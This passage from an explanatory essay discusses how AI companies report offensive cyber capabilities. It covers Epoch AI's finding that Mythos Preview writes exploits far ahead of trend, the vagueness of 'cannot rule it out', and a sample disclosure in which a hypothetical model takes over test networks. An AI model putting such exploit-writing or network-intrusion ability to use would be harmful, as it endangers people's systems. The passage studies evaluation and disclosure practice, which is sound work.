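Epoch AI examined the public evidence for two claims that the argument had treated as one. It concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. But it couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because companies had also begun to spend much more on looking for them. So the claim about writing exploits wasn't hype, but the claim about finding flaws might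 have been. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release was weak evidence either way, because safeguards may have worked or attackers may have needed more time.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. As Herley's argument implies, no test can show that a model will never do something, so a company could say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any model and never be wrong. The phrase covers a 2% chance as well as a 60% chance. If a company uses it for every release, readers will learn to ignore it, even when the danger is much greater than usual.

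Defenders of precaution argue that waiting for proof is unsafe. Testing takes months, and a test that stops too early or uses poor tools can miss an ability that attackers later find. The first clear proof might be a real attack. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but a company should still describe the evidence it has. Precaution can also do harm, since a restriction that keeps a model from attackers may also keep it from people who want to repair their own software.

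A company can answer much of the criticism by adding what it tested, what it will do in the meantime and what would change its mind. For example, it might write of a hypothetical model: "In our tests, the model took over two of five networks that had up-to-date protections but no security staff. We have not tested it against a staffed network, and we think it has a 10–30% chance of succeeding there. Until we have, only 20 approved organisations may use it without restrictions. We will lift this limit if it fails in 60 attempts, with a large budget, on several networks that are easier to attack than real ones." Outsiders could then dispute the 10–30% estimate or ask why 60 attempts are enough.
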